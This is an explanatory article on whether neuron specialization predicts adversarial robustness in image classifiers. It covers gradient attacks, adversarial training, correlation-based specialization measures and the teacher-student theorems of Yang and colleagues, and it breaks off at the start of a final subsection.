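# Neuron specialization as a predictor of adversarial robustness in neural networks

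## Specialized neurons and adversarial examples

Neuron specialization is the degree to which each neuron in a neural network responds to one identifiable feature of the input rather than to a mixture of several. Adversarial robustness is a network's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone makes small, deliberately chosen changes to its inputs. Ordinary training produces almost none of this robustness. An image classifier that is right on 95 of 100 test images can be wrong on all 100 after changes that a person would hardly notice. Researchers still disagree about why. In *Understanding Robustness in Teacher-Student Setting*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2021) hypothesized that the weakness comes from neurons that have failed to specialize, and in their experiments networks with more specialized neurons were harder to fool.

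### What a neuron computes

A classifier receives its input as a list of numbers. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as cats, trucks and airplanes. For each image, the list holds 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 brightness values between 0 and 1. Several layers of neurons convert these values into one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's prediction.

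A neuron in one of the layers between input and output, a hidden neuron, does a short calculation. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. The cut at zero goes by the name of rectified linear unit, or ReLU. For neuron $j$ with incoming weights $\mathbf{w}_j$ and bias $b_j$, the output on an input $\mathbf{x}$ is

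$$a_j(\mathbf{x}) = \max(0,\ \mathbf{w}_j \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_j).$$

This number is the neuron's activation. It passes to the next layer through the outgoing weights, one for each neuron or class score in that layer. The incoming weights determine what the neuron responds to, while its effect on the network's output depends on the outgoing weights. A neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero has no effect on the output, whatever it responds to.

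A neuron with four inputs, weights (1, −1, 1, −1) and no bias responds to one pattern, in which the first and third values together are brighter than the second and fourth. On the input (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5), the weighted sum is 0.6 − 0.4 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.2, so the activation is 0.2. On (0.4, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5), the sum is −0.2 and the activation is 0.

Many image networks are convolutional, which means that a neuron applies the same weights at every position of the image. In the first layer of the networks that Yang and colleagues trained, each neuron has 27 weights, which cover a patch of 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, and the network computes an activation for each of 900 overlapping patches. The activations from one set of weights form a channel, which counts as one neuron.

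### How a small change fools a classifier

If we remove the ReLU from the four-input neuron and classify inputs by the sign of the sum, with positive meaning "cat" and negative meaning "dog", we get a linear classifier. It gives the input (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5) a score of 0.2, which means "cat", and we assume this is correct.

An attacker may change each value by at most 0.06. The attacker does the most damage by lowering the values with positive weights and raising those with negative ones, which gives (0.54, 0.46, 0.44, 0.56). The score falls to −0.04, and the answer flips to "dog". The changed input is an adversarial example. Each value changed only slightly, but all four changes lowered the score, by 0.24 in total.

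Changing every value by $\varepsilon$ can shift a linear score by $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$, a sum that grows with the number of inputs. With 3,072 inputs and weights of 1 or −1, a change of 8/255 (about 0.031) per value can shift the score by about 96. Deep networks are not linear, so this arithmetic explains at most part of their sensitivity to small changes.

Researchers commonly measure the size of a change in two ways. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value, 0.06 in the example. The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, 0.12 in the example. An $\ell_\infty$ limit lets the attacker alter every value a little, while an $\ell_2$ limit also allows one large change in one place if the rest of the image stays nearly fixed. The usual limits on CIFAR-10 are 8/255 for $\ell_\infty$ and 0.5 for $\ell_2$. These are far from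 equivalent, since moving all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an $\ell_2$ norm of about 1.7.

For a linear classifier the weights show the attacker which way to push. For a deep network the attacker uses the gradient of the loss. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is a number that measures how wrong the output is, and its gradient with respect to the input gives the rate at which the loss rises or falls as each input value changes. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step of the full permitted size in the direction that raises the loss:

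$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\mathbf{x}} \mathcal{L}(f(\mathbf{x}), y)\big),$$

where $f$ is the network and $y$ the correct label. On the four-input classifier, FGSM yields exactly the change worked out above. In a deep network the gradient itself varies from place to place, so a direction that looks harmful at the start may stop being harmful partway. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each:

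$$\mathbf{x}^{(t+1)} = \Pi\Big(\mathbf{x}^{(t)} + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\mathbf{x}} \mathcal{L}(f(\mathbf{x}^{(t)}), y)\big)\Big).$$

The projection $\Pi$ moves the result back to the nearest valid image within $\varepsilon$ of the original. For example, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) use ten steps of 2/255 with a limit of 8/255 in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*. Without the projection, those steps could change a pixel value by up to 20/255.

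The same attacks serve as a defence. Standard training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to lower the loss on unmodified inputs. Adversarial training first attacks each training input and then lowers the loss on the attacked version:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\mathbf{x}_i' - \mathbf{x}_i\| \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(\mathbf{x}_i'), y_i).$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which PGD solves approximately, and the outer minimum is the usual training problem. Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, credit Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy with the original version of adversarial training, which used FGSM, and Madry and colleagues with the stronger PGD version.

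### Robust accuracy

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) defines robust accuracy as the fraction of test images for which no change within the limit makes the network wrong. Researchers can't test every change, so they run a set of strong attacks and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. The measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound, and a better attack could lower it.

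Robust accuracy can therefore be interpreted only alongside the type and size of the attack. Huang and colleagues tested one adversarially trained network under several attacks. It classified 84.62% of unmodified CIFAR-10 images correctly, 78.58% under an $\ell_\infty$ attack of size 2/255, 55.27% at 8/255, and 62.28% under an $\ell_2$ attack of size 0.5. The choice of norm can matter even more. Suri and Evans (2020), in *One Neuron to Fool Them All*, attacked a network adversarially trained against $\ell_2$ changes. PGD succeeded on 34.8% of inputs at an $\ell_2$ size of 0.5, and on 71.2% at an $\ell_\infty$ size of 8/255.

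Robust accuracy also depends on the attack used, even when the perturbation's norm and size are fixed. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports 51.31% for one training method under a 50-step PGD attack at 8/255, but 42.43% under AutoAttack at the same size.

AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks commonly used to measure adversarial robustness. Some of the attacks use the network's gradients, and others use only its outputs. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, uses AutoAttack as its standard test. The paper that introduced the leaderboard, *RobustBench*, also invites outsiders to submit stronger attacks tailored to particular networks, so that defences do not just adapt to AutoAttack. Such attacks can expose weaknesses that AutoAttack misses. One network on the leaderboard scores 71.28% under AutoAttack, but only 64.20% when the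 evaluators add adversarial examples built against the network it was derived from.

As of mid-2026, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is about 75% for $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of size 8/255. A large convolutional network from 2024, which Bartoldson and colleagues trained with 300 million additional synthetic images, ranks first on the leaderboard at 73.71%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked it first in June 2026. A modified version scores 75.28% under AutoAttack and 73.10% under a stronger attack. In 2025, Wu and colleagues reached 74.97% under AutoAttack with a vision transformer that the leaderboard does not list. The PGD-trained network that Madry and colleagues published in 2018 scores 44.04%. The leaderboard's example of standard training scores 0.0%, although it classifies 94.78% of unmodified images correctly.

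*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the leaderboard's networks with standard networks of the same or a similar design. In this category, the robust networks were on average 7.59 percentage points less accurate on unmodified images. Also, 75% is still low for changes that do not fool people. Salvatore and colleagues judge that neural networks are still far less robust than human vision.

### Robust and non-robust features

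Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many adversarial examples arise from patterns in images that do predict the class but that a tiny change can reverse. Training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not a person can see it.

They made this precise for two classes, with labels $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. A feature, in their sense, is any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, so a neuron's activation is one. The feature is useful if it correlates with the label on average:

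$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(\mathbf{x})\,] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0.$$

It is a robust feature if it stays useful after an attacker has made the worst permitted change $\delta$ to every input:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(\mathbf{x})} y \cdot f(\mathbf{x}+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0.$$

A useful, non-robust feature passes the first test and fails the second.

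The score of the four-input classifier can be either a robust or a non-robust feature (leaving aside a rescaling step in the formal definition). Suppose the score averages 0.2 in the correct direction. An attacker who may change each input by up to 0.06 can lower the average by 0.24, to −0.04, so the feature is non-robust. If the limit is 0.02, the attacker can lower the average by only 0.08, to 0.12, so the feature is robust. Whether a feature is robust therefore depends, like robust accuracy, on which changes the attacker is allowed to make.

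Ilyas and colleagues supported the account with two artificial training sets. For the first, they rebuilt each training image by starting from an unrelated image and adjusting its pixels until its activations in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network matched those of the original. The rebuilt images kept the features that the robust network used and, as far as possible, made all others useless. Standard training on these images, without attacks, produced a classifier with good accuracy on the ordinary test set and substantial robustness. When they repeated the procedure with a standard network, the resulting classifier was accurate but had almost no robustness.

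For the second set, they gave each image a small adversarial change that made a standard network assign it to another class, then relabelled the image with that class. To a person, nearly every label is wrong, such as "cat" on a picture of a dog. A network trained on this set still did well on ordinary, correctly labelled test images, so the small changes must have carried real information about the new classes.

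This is strong evidence that non-robust features exist and that standard networks rely on them. It does not show that every adversarial example exploits such features, and Ilyas and colleagues point out that Nakkiran constructed some that do not.

### Does specialization make a network harder to fool?

A network whose neurons each respond to one feature might be harder to fool, because a neuron that mixes several features can change its activation for several unrelated reasons, and an attacker needs only one of them. However, the one feature a specialized neuron responds to may be non-robust, meaning that a tiny change to the input can reverse it. An attacker could then manipulate the neuron easily even if it responded to nothing else.

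An attack can succeed by targeting a single neuron. Suri and Evans measured how far the output of a neuron in the last hidden layer must move before the network's answer changes, then searched for small input changes that would move one chosen neuron that far. Against a standard CIFAR-10 network at an $\ell_\infty$ size of 8/255, attacks through the single most sensitive neuron succeeded on 34.1% of inputs. Trying each of the 16 most sensitive neurons in turn raised this to 99.9%, matching PGD against the whole network. Removing the most sensitive 20% of neurons lowered both accuracy and robustness. Their measure captures how much a neuron influences the answer but not what the neuron responds to.

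Researchers have measured specialization in four main ways:

- Match to a teacher's neurons: a fixed network, the teacher, defines the correct outputs, a student network learns to reproduce them, and the measure is how closely the activations of the best-matching student neuron correlate with those of each teacher neuron.
- Alignment with clusters: where the data fall into clusters, a specialized neuron has weights that point towards the centre of one cluster and not towards an average of several.
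- Class selectivity: this is a score from 0 to 1 for how much more strongly a neuron responds to its preferred class than to the other classes.
- Absence of superposition: a network is specialized in this sense if it does not pack more features into a layer than the layer has neurons, which would force features to share directions and interfere.

These measures can give different results for the same neuron. Suppose a student neuron exactly copies a teacher neuron that responds to horizontal edges. The match is perfect, but the student's class selectivity may be close to zero because horizontal edges occur in photographs of both cats and trucks. Or suppose the cats in a data set form two clusters, one of faces and one of whole bodies. A neuron whose weights average the two centres may respond only to cats, and so be highly selective for the class, without aligning with either cluster.

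## Measuring specialization with sorted best-correlation curves

Judging whether a neuron responds to a single feature requires a list of features. Nobody has such a list for photographs. Horizontal edges surely belong on it, but fur could count as one feature or a dozen. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by using a teacher, the fixed network that defines the correct outputs. The teacher's hidden neurons serve as the list, and a student neuron counts as specialized if its activations closely follow those of one teacher neuron.

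### The teacher as an oracle

The teacher-student setting goes back at least to Gardner and Derrida in 1989. *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (Jarvis, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual version, in which both the teacher's weights and the inputs are random. In 1995 Saad and Solla showed that in simple networks of this kind, each student neuron comes to align with one teacher neuron. Researchers call this alignment specialization.

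Yang and colleagues used a more realistic teacher, a convolutional network with four layers of 64 neurons trained on CIFAR-10. They then removed the neurons with little influence on later layers, which left 45, 32, 32 and 20. Their student had the same depth and about a tenth more neurons per layer (50, 35, 35 and 22). The training loss compared only the final outputs of the two networks, so any match between their hidden neurons is a by-product of learning the task.

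The teacher-student setting resembles distillation, a common technique for training a small network to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, and the training steps can be identical. However, the teacher in distillation can be wrong because it approximates something else, such as what a photograph really shows. In the teacher-student setting, the teacher is an oracle, correct by definition. If it labels a picture of a dog "cat", then "cat" is the right answer, so it has no adversarial examples. *Student Specialization in Deep Rectified Networks With Finite Width and Input Dimension* (Tian, 2019) suggests viewing both networks in distillation as students, whose real teacher is an oracle that nobody can inspect.

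The teacher's computation is correct by definition, so we can treat its first-layer neurons as 45 correct features. A "feature" here is whatever one teacher neuron computes, even if a person wouldn't recognize it. A teacher trained on photographs may well have a neuron that responds to parts of both cats and cars. A student neuron that copies it counts as perfectly specialized, even though we would ordinarily call it mixed.

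### From activations to a curve

The measurement starts by running both networks on the same $N$ inputs and recording every neuron's activations. Neurons differ in how large their activations typically are, so we standardize each neuron's list by subtracting its mean $\mu$ and dividing by its standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\tilde{a}(\mathbf{x}_i) = \frac{a(\mathbf{x}_i) - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

The normalized correlation between student neuron $k$ and teacher neuron $j$ is the average product of their standardized activations, with a star marking the teacher:

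$$\rho_{kj} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde{a}_k(\mathbf{x}_i)\,\tilde{a}^*_j(\mathbf{x}_i).$$

This is the Pearson correlation. It is 1 if the two lists rise and fall in exact proportion, around 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one falls in exact proportion as the other rises. For example, if a teacher neuron has activations 0, 0, 1 and 3 on four inputs and a student neuron has 0, 1, 1 and 2, standardizing gives about (−0.82, −0.82, 0, 1.63) and (−1.41, 0, 0, 1.41). The products of the matching values add up to 3.46, and dividing by 4 gives a correlation of 0.87.

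For each teacher neuron, we then take the highest correlation that any student neuron in the same layer has with it. This is the teacher neuron's best correlation:

$$\hat\rho_j = \max_k\, \rho_{kj}.$$

The sorted best-correlation curve plots the best correlation of each teacher neuron in a layer, in sorted order. Each layer has its own curve, so the four-layer teacher has curves of 45, 32, 32 and 20 points. A higher curve means more specialization. Averaging a curve's points gives the mean best correlation, which summarizes the layer's specialization in one number.

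In an invented example, a layer has three teacher neurons and four student neurons. The teacher neurons respond to horizontal edges, blue patches and violet patches.

| Teacher neuron | Student 1 | Student 2 | Student 3 | Student 4 | Best correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal edges | 0.97 | 0.31 | −0.05 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Blue patches | 0.24 | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.88 |
| Violet patches | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.62 |

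The sorted curve runs through 0.97, 0.88 and 0.62, and the mean best correlation is 2.47 / 3 = 0.823.

Yang and colleagues call a neuron specialized if its correlation is above 0.9 and unspecialized if it is below 0.8. In the example, the student has matched horizontal edges and missed violet patches, while blue patches fall between the two cut-offs. The square of a correlation is the share of one neuron's variation that a straight-line fit on the other can predict, which is 81% at 0.9 and 64% at 0.8. The cut-offs are conventions, and Tian counted a teacher neuron as matched only above 0.95, where the share is 90%.

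The measure comes from *Luck Matters* (Tian, Jiang and colleagues, 2019), which used the mean best correlation to track students during training. The students had ten times as many neurons per layer as the teacher. With an endless supply of random inputs, the mean rose towards 1 in the lowest layer and more slowly in the layers above. It stalled when the inputs came from a finite set, probably because some neurons were then active on very few of them.

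*Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) used a sorted curve earlier. It trained image networks from different random starting weights and matched each first-layer neuron in one network with the most correlated neuron in another, counting the activation at every image position as a separate value. The curve for 96 neurons fell from nearly 1 to about 0.3. Neither network was known to be correct, so a low point meant only that the two had learned different things. With a teacher, a low point means that the student lacks a close copy of something known to be part of the correct computation.

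### Shared matches and spare neurons

In the table, student 2 is the best match for both blue and violet patches. Violet contains a lot of blue, so a blue detector's output partly correlates with a violet detector's. The 0.62 for violet therefore comes from a neuron that has specialized in blue.

Li and colleagues compared best matching with one-to-one matching, which uses each neuron at most once. In the example, one-to-one matching pairs violet patches with student 3 at a correlation of 0.44, and the mean drops from 0.823 to 0.763. In their networks, the two methods agreed for most neurons, especially the well-matched ones, but where they disagreed, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match. One-to-one matching can be too strict. Li and colleagues suggest that one network may use six neurons to represent faces and another only five, which would leave the sixth with an almost unrelated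 partner.

Shared matches distort the mean more than the count of specialized neurons. One student neuron can have a correlation above 0.9 with two teacher neurons only if those two have a correlation above 0.62 with each other. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, state that an equal mixture of $n$ uncorrelated features, such as teacher neurons, has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{n}$ with each, which is 0.71 for two features and 0.58 for three. Mixed neurons can therefore raise the low end of a curve, but a strict cut-off excludes most of them.

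Several student neurons can also match the same teacher neuron. Student neurons 1 and 4 both detect horizontal edges, and deleting neuron 4 would leave the curve unchanged. Jarvis and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which a network is specialized if one neuron accounts for a feature while the others stay inactive, so duplicates count against it. To see how duplicates were spread, Yang and colleagues took three student networks with different starting weights and counted the student neurons that matched each teacher neuron with a correlation above 0.9. The counts were almost uniform across teacher neurons.

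A more serious problem is that the curve has one point per teacher neuron, so it leaves out student neurons that match no teacher neuron. We could add a hundred badly mixed neurons to the student in the table without lowering any of its three best correlations. Yet Yang and colleagues hypothesize that unspecialized student neurons make a network easy to fool. The curve measures how much of the teacher the student has copied and gives only indirect evidence about the student's other neurons.

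### Width and chance

Adding student neurons can never lower a best correlation and will often raise it by chance. Yang and colleagues used 17 directions to describe the main variation in the image patches that reach their first layer. If the inputs varied equally in 17 directions and there were no ReLU, the correlation between two neurons would equal the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors. In a student with random first-layer weights, the best of 50 neurons would then typically reach a correlation of about 0.53 with a given teacher neuron, and the best of 500 about 0.67. Real patches vary much more in some directions than in others, which pushes these chance values higher still, so a best correlation of 0.62 may not reflect any learning.

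Tian and colleagues varied the width of their students from 1 to 50 times the teacher's and found that wider students ended with higher mean best correlations. They attribute this to learning, because among many neurons a few happen to start close to a teacher neuron, and training moves them closer. That is plausible, but some of the rise would occur even in untrained students. Yang and colleagues' comparisons between training methods avoid this problem because all their students had the same width.

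*Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) shows that best matches can mislead when networks differ in width. If two three-neuron networks have nothing in common and a third network contains copies of all six neurons, averaging best correlations gives each small network a perfect score of 1 against the large one, although they score 0 against each other. Khosla and Williams propose soft matching instead. This method gives every neuron in both networks a fixed share of the total matching weight and distributes all of it among one or more partners in the other network. Each small network then scores 0.5 against the large one. The student in the table scores 0.68 by this method, because its duplicate and its poorly matched neuron now count. However, soft matching would penalize those neurons even if they had no effect on the student's output.

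Another approach keeps the best match and subtracts the match expected by chance. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) studied a related problem, which arises when researchers compare many pairs of layers in two networks and report the highest similarity. For unrelated networks, the expected maximum rises with the number of comparisons $M$, by at most a multiple of $\sqrt{\log M}$. To correct for this, Gröger et al. shuffle the inputs so that one network's response to an image is paired with the other's response to a different image. They recompute the maximum over many shuffles and set the score to zero unless the original maximum exceeds nearly all of the shuffled ones.

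Shuffling would correct sorted curves very little, because with 10,000 independent inputs the highest of 50 accidental correlations is only about 0.02. Random weight vectors that happen to point in similar directions also produce real correlations on the data, but shuffling removes these from the baseline. An untrained student of the same width would be a better baseline.

### Scale, influence and identity

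Multiplying a student neuron's activations by ten doesn't change any of its correlations. Li and colleagues chose correlation partly for this reason. The choice is sensible for a ReLU network because we can double a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights without changing the network's output.

A curve gives every teacher neuron one point, regardless of how much the teacher's output depends on it. Tian built teachers of 20 neurons in which the size of neuron $j$'s outgoing weights was proportional to $1/j^p$. With $p = 1$, the twentieth neuron has a twentieth of the first one's outgoing weight. Students quickly matched the neurons with large outgoing weights and often left those with small ones unmatched, especially when $p$ was large. A curve can therefore drop at the low end because of neurons that barely affect the output. Weighting each point by the size of the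 teacher neuron's outgoing weights would fix this.

In the same work's experiments on two-layer networks with 10 teacher neurons and up to 100 student neurons, the student neurons that correlated poorly with every teacher neuron ended up with small outgoing weights. If that held in general, the curve would lose little by leaving these neurons out. But training can stop before their weights have shrunk, and the curve would not show whether they had, so it makes sense to report the outgoing weights as well.

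Sorting also discards which feature each correlation belongs to. A student that matched violet patches at 0.97 and horizontal edges at 0.62 would have the same curve as the student in the table, though the two might fail on different images. Even if one student's curve is higher at every point, that student may still match some teacher neurons worse than the other does. Averaging discards more information. Three best correlations of 0.823 have the same mean as 0.97, 0.88 and 0.62, but 0.823 is below the cut-off for a specialized neuron. Plotting the teacher neurons in a fixed order would keep their identities.

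A curve also describes only one training run, and the starting weights can affect whether a student specializes. Earlier work had found that students with smooth, S-shaped activation functions specialize and ReLU students do not. Jarvis and colleagues chose starting weights that led a ReLU student to specialize and kept a student with an S-shaped activation function from doing so. Comparing two training methods fairly therefore requires several students per method.

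### Errors that ordinary inputs do not reveal

The weakness that matters most for robustness is that the correlations depend on the inputs used to compute them. Suppose a teacher neuron has weights (1, 1) on two neighbouring pixels, and a student neuron has weights (3, −1). If the two pixels always have the same brightness $t$, both neurons compute $2t$, and their correlation is exactly 1. If an attacker then changes the pixels from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.56, 0.44), the teacher neuron's activation stays at 1.0, but the student neuron's rises to 1.24.

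No amount of ordinary data would expose this error, because the two pixels never differ in such data. Real images are less extreme, but neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, and the 27 numbers in a first-layer patch vary very little in some directions. Yang and colleagues divide a student neuron's weight error into an in-plane deviation, which lies within the directions the data occupy, and an out-of-plane deviation, which is the rest. A perfect correlation on ordinary images shows only that the in-plane deviation is zero.

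They mention two ways to check the rest. One is to compute the correlations on inputs that vary outside the usual directions, such as noisy images or adversarial examples. The other is to compare the weights directly. Comparing weights works in the first layer, where teacher and student neurons receive the same 27 numbers, but not in the second, where a teacher neuron has 45 incoming channels and a student neuron has 50.

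### Without a teacher

Outside the teacher-student setting there is no oracle, so researchers have to get their list of features elsewhere. Many use a second trained network, as Li and colleagues did. *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) ranks the neurons of translation networks by their highest correlation with any neuron in other trained networks. The reasoning is that a feature several networks learn independently is probably real.

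Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, applied this idea to five copies of GPT-2 trained from different starting weights. They computed each neuron's best correlation over 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words), then subtracted its best correlation with random mixtures of the other network's neurons. This baseline preserves most of what a layer represents but scrambles which neuron represents it. In the medium-sized model, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons beat the baseline by more than 0.5, a threshold they acknowledge has no principled basis. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) uses the same threshold to follow neurons that exceed it through training.

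The neurons that passed usually had a clear interpretation, such as responding when the previous token contains a comma. The other 99% may also respond to features that both networks have. Longon and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to represent 64 known features with 32 neurons. Both networks in a pair represented nearly all of the features, yet almost every neuron's best correlation with the other network, computed from its weights on the shared features, was below 0.5 because the networks had combined the features differently. For example, a neuron that combines features 1 and 2 correlates at only 0.5 with one that combines features 2 and 3. A low curve can therefore mean either that features are missing or that the networks mix them differently, including when the two networks are a student and its teacher.

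Brain recordings can also serve as the reference. Robinson and Bonner (2025), in *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?*, predicted one person's brain responses to photographs from a network's activations, then repeated the prediction with only the most useful neurons. They counted a network as having specialized neurons if a few neurons did nearly as well as the whole layer and better than the same number of random mixtures of neurons. Whether a network passed this test depended on both its training and its design.

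Researchers also try to learn the list from the network itself. A sparse autoencoder is a small added network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a much longer list of candidate features, few of which are active at once. Longon and colleagues found that replacing neurons with these candidates sharply increased the match between networks of 16 or 32 neurons but reduced it between networks of 8. But such a list may fit only the network it came from. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) applied a list learned from one copy of a small language model, Pythia-70m, to copies trained from other starting weights. In each comparison, at most 8.3% of the candidate features had a correlation above 0.5 between the two copies. Rotating one copy's activations to align with the other's raised the share to between 15% and 51%, so about half or more of the features still had no good counterpart.

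## Why unmatched neurons could make a network easy to fool

Yang and colleagues argue that training forces student neurons to match teacher neurons only in directions where the training inputs vary. A student neuron's weights can take almost any value in other directions, and an attacker can exploit the resulting difference between student and teacher. Their argument extends a theorem that Tian proved for data that vary in every direction.

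### Why student neurons match at all

Tian's theorem concerns a teacher and a student with one layer of hidden neurons each. Their outputs are

$$f^*(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_j \mathbf{v}^*_j \max(0, \mathbf{w}^*_j \cdot \mathbf{x}), \qquad f(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_k \mathbf{v}_k \max(0, \mathbf{w}_k \cdot \mathbf{x}),$$

where $\mathbf{w}$ stands for a neuron's incoming weights, $\mathbf{v}$ for its outgoing weights (one number per output), and a star marks the teacher. The bias counts as one more weight, on an extra input that is always 1. The student learns by reducing the squared distance between the two outputs. On an input where student neuron $k$ is active, the gradient that reaches it is, up to sign,

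$$g_k(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{v}_k \cdot \big(f^*(\mathbf{x}) - f(\mathbf{x})\big) = \sum_j \alpha_{jk} \max(0, \mathbf{w}^*_j \cdot \mathbf{x}) - \sum_{k'} \beta_{k'k} \max(0, \mathbf{w}_{k'} \cdot \mathbf{x}).$$

Here $\alpha_{jk} = \mathbf{v}^*_j \cdot \mathbf{v}_k$ measures how much teacher neuron $j$ and student neuron $k$ push the output in the same direction, and $\beta_{k'k} = \mathbf{v}_{k'} \cdot \mathbf{v}_k$ does the same for student neurons $k'$ and $k$.

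Tian assumes that training has brought this gradient to zero at every point of a data region that has some thickness in every direction. The right-hand side is then a sum of ReLU functions that equals zero wherever neuron $k$ is active. Each function is flat on one side of the boundary $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x} = 0$ and slopes on the other, so it has a kink at the boundary. The sum is zero on both sides and so has no kink, which means another neuron must cancel the kink of teacher neuron $j$. Only a neuron with the same boundary can do this, and Tian also assumes that no two teacher neurons share a boundary, so it must be a student neuron.

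For this to work, the boundary of teacher neuron $j$ has to pass through the part of the data region where some student neuron $k$ is active, and $\alpha_{jk}$ must not be zero. Tian then says that $k$ observes $j$. The theorem is that every observed teacher neuron has some student neuron aligned with it, though not necessarily the observer. Without ReLUs there would be no kinks, and Tian notes that purely linear networks do not specialize.

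The same reasoning applies to a student neuron that shares its boundary with no other neuron. Nothing can cancel its kink, so its outgoing weights must be zero if enough other student neurons observe it.

### Data that lie in a subspace

Yang and colleagues replaced the thick data region with one inside a subspace $\mathcal{X}$ that has fewer dimensions than the input. Every data point then has the form $\mathbf{x} = U\mathbf{y} + \mathbf{x}_0$, where the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors along $\mathcal{X}$, $\mathbf{y}$ holds the point's coordinates within it, and $\mathbf{x}_0$ is a fixed offset. Writing the bias $b$ separately, a neuron's weighted sum becomes

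$$\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b = (U^\top \mathbf{w}) \cdot \mathbf{y} + (\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x}_0 + b).$$

On the data, the neuron behaves as if its incoming weights were $U^\top \mathbf{w}$. The coordinates $\mathbf{y}$ do fill their own smaller space, so Tian's argument applies there, as long as the teacher neurons still have distinct boundaries within it. This gives Yang and colleagues' Theorem 1: for each observed teacher neuron $j$ there is a student neuron $k$ with

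$$\mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal{X}}[\mathbf{w}_k] = \lambda\, \mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal{X}}[\mathbf{w}^*_j], \qquad \lambda > 0,$$

where $\mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal{X}}$ keeps the part of a vector that lies in $\mathcal{X}$. The condition leaves the rest of $\mathbf{w}_k$ free. That part can be as large as we like without changing the student's output on a single training input.

Real gradients are never exactly zero, and real data are thin in some directions rather than perfectly flat. Theorem 2 covers this case. Suppose that the gradient is at most $\tau$ at every data point, that student neuron $k$ observes teacher neuron $j$, and that $\mathcal{U}$ is any subspace we want to check. Then some student neuron $k'$ satisfies

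$$\sin \theta^{\,\mathcal{U}}_{jk'} \le \frac{M_j(\mathcal{U})\, K\, \tau}{\alpha_{jk}}.$$

Here $\theta^{\,\mathcal{U}}_{jk'}$ is the angle between the two neurons' weights after projection onto $\mathcal{U}$, and $K$ is the total number of hidden neurons in the two networks. The factor $M_j(\mathcal{U})$ is proportional to $1/r$, where $r$ is the radius of the largest ball that fits into the data along neuron $j$'s boundary within $\mathcal{U}$.

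The proof shows by contradiction that no point on neuron $j$'s boundary is far from all other boundaries. If there were such a point, we could take a step of length $5\tau/\alpha_{jk}$ from it to each side. All other neurons are linear over this short stretch, so adding the gradient's values at the two outer points and subtracting twice the value in the middle leaves only the kink of neuron $j$, which contributes $5\tau$. But each value is at most $\tau$, so the combination can't exceed $4\tau$. Narrow bands around the other boundaries must therefore cover the whole ball. The band around a boundary that crosses neuron $j$'s at a steep angle covers only a thin strip, so at least one boundary must cross at a very small angle, which makes the weights of the neuron it belongs to nearly parallel to neuron $j$'s.

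When the data vary less, the ball is smaller and the guarantee is weaker. If the bound on the sine is 0.02 when $r = 1$, the angle is at most about one degree. When $r = 0.01$, the bound is 2, which doesn't restrict the angle because a sine never exceeds 1.

Corollary 1 extends the result on unmatched neurons in the same way. If the projected weights of student neuron $k'$ make an angle with a sine of at least $c_0$ with those of every other neuron in either network, then

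$$\|\mathbf{v}_{k'}\| \le \frac{\|Q^{-1}\|_1\, M_{k'}(\mathcal{U})\, K\, \tau}{c_0}.$$

The matrix $Q$ holds the outgoing weights of $C$ student neurons that observe $k'$, where $C$ is the number of outputs (ten for CIFAR-10). Each observer limits how far $\mathbf{v}_{k'}$ can extend in the direction of that observer's outgoing weights. If the $C$ observers' weight vectors are linearly independent, these limits together bound the whole vector $\mathbf{v}_{k'}$.

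### A student that is perfect on a plane

From these results Yang and colleagues derive an approximate model of a trained student:

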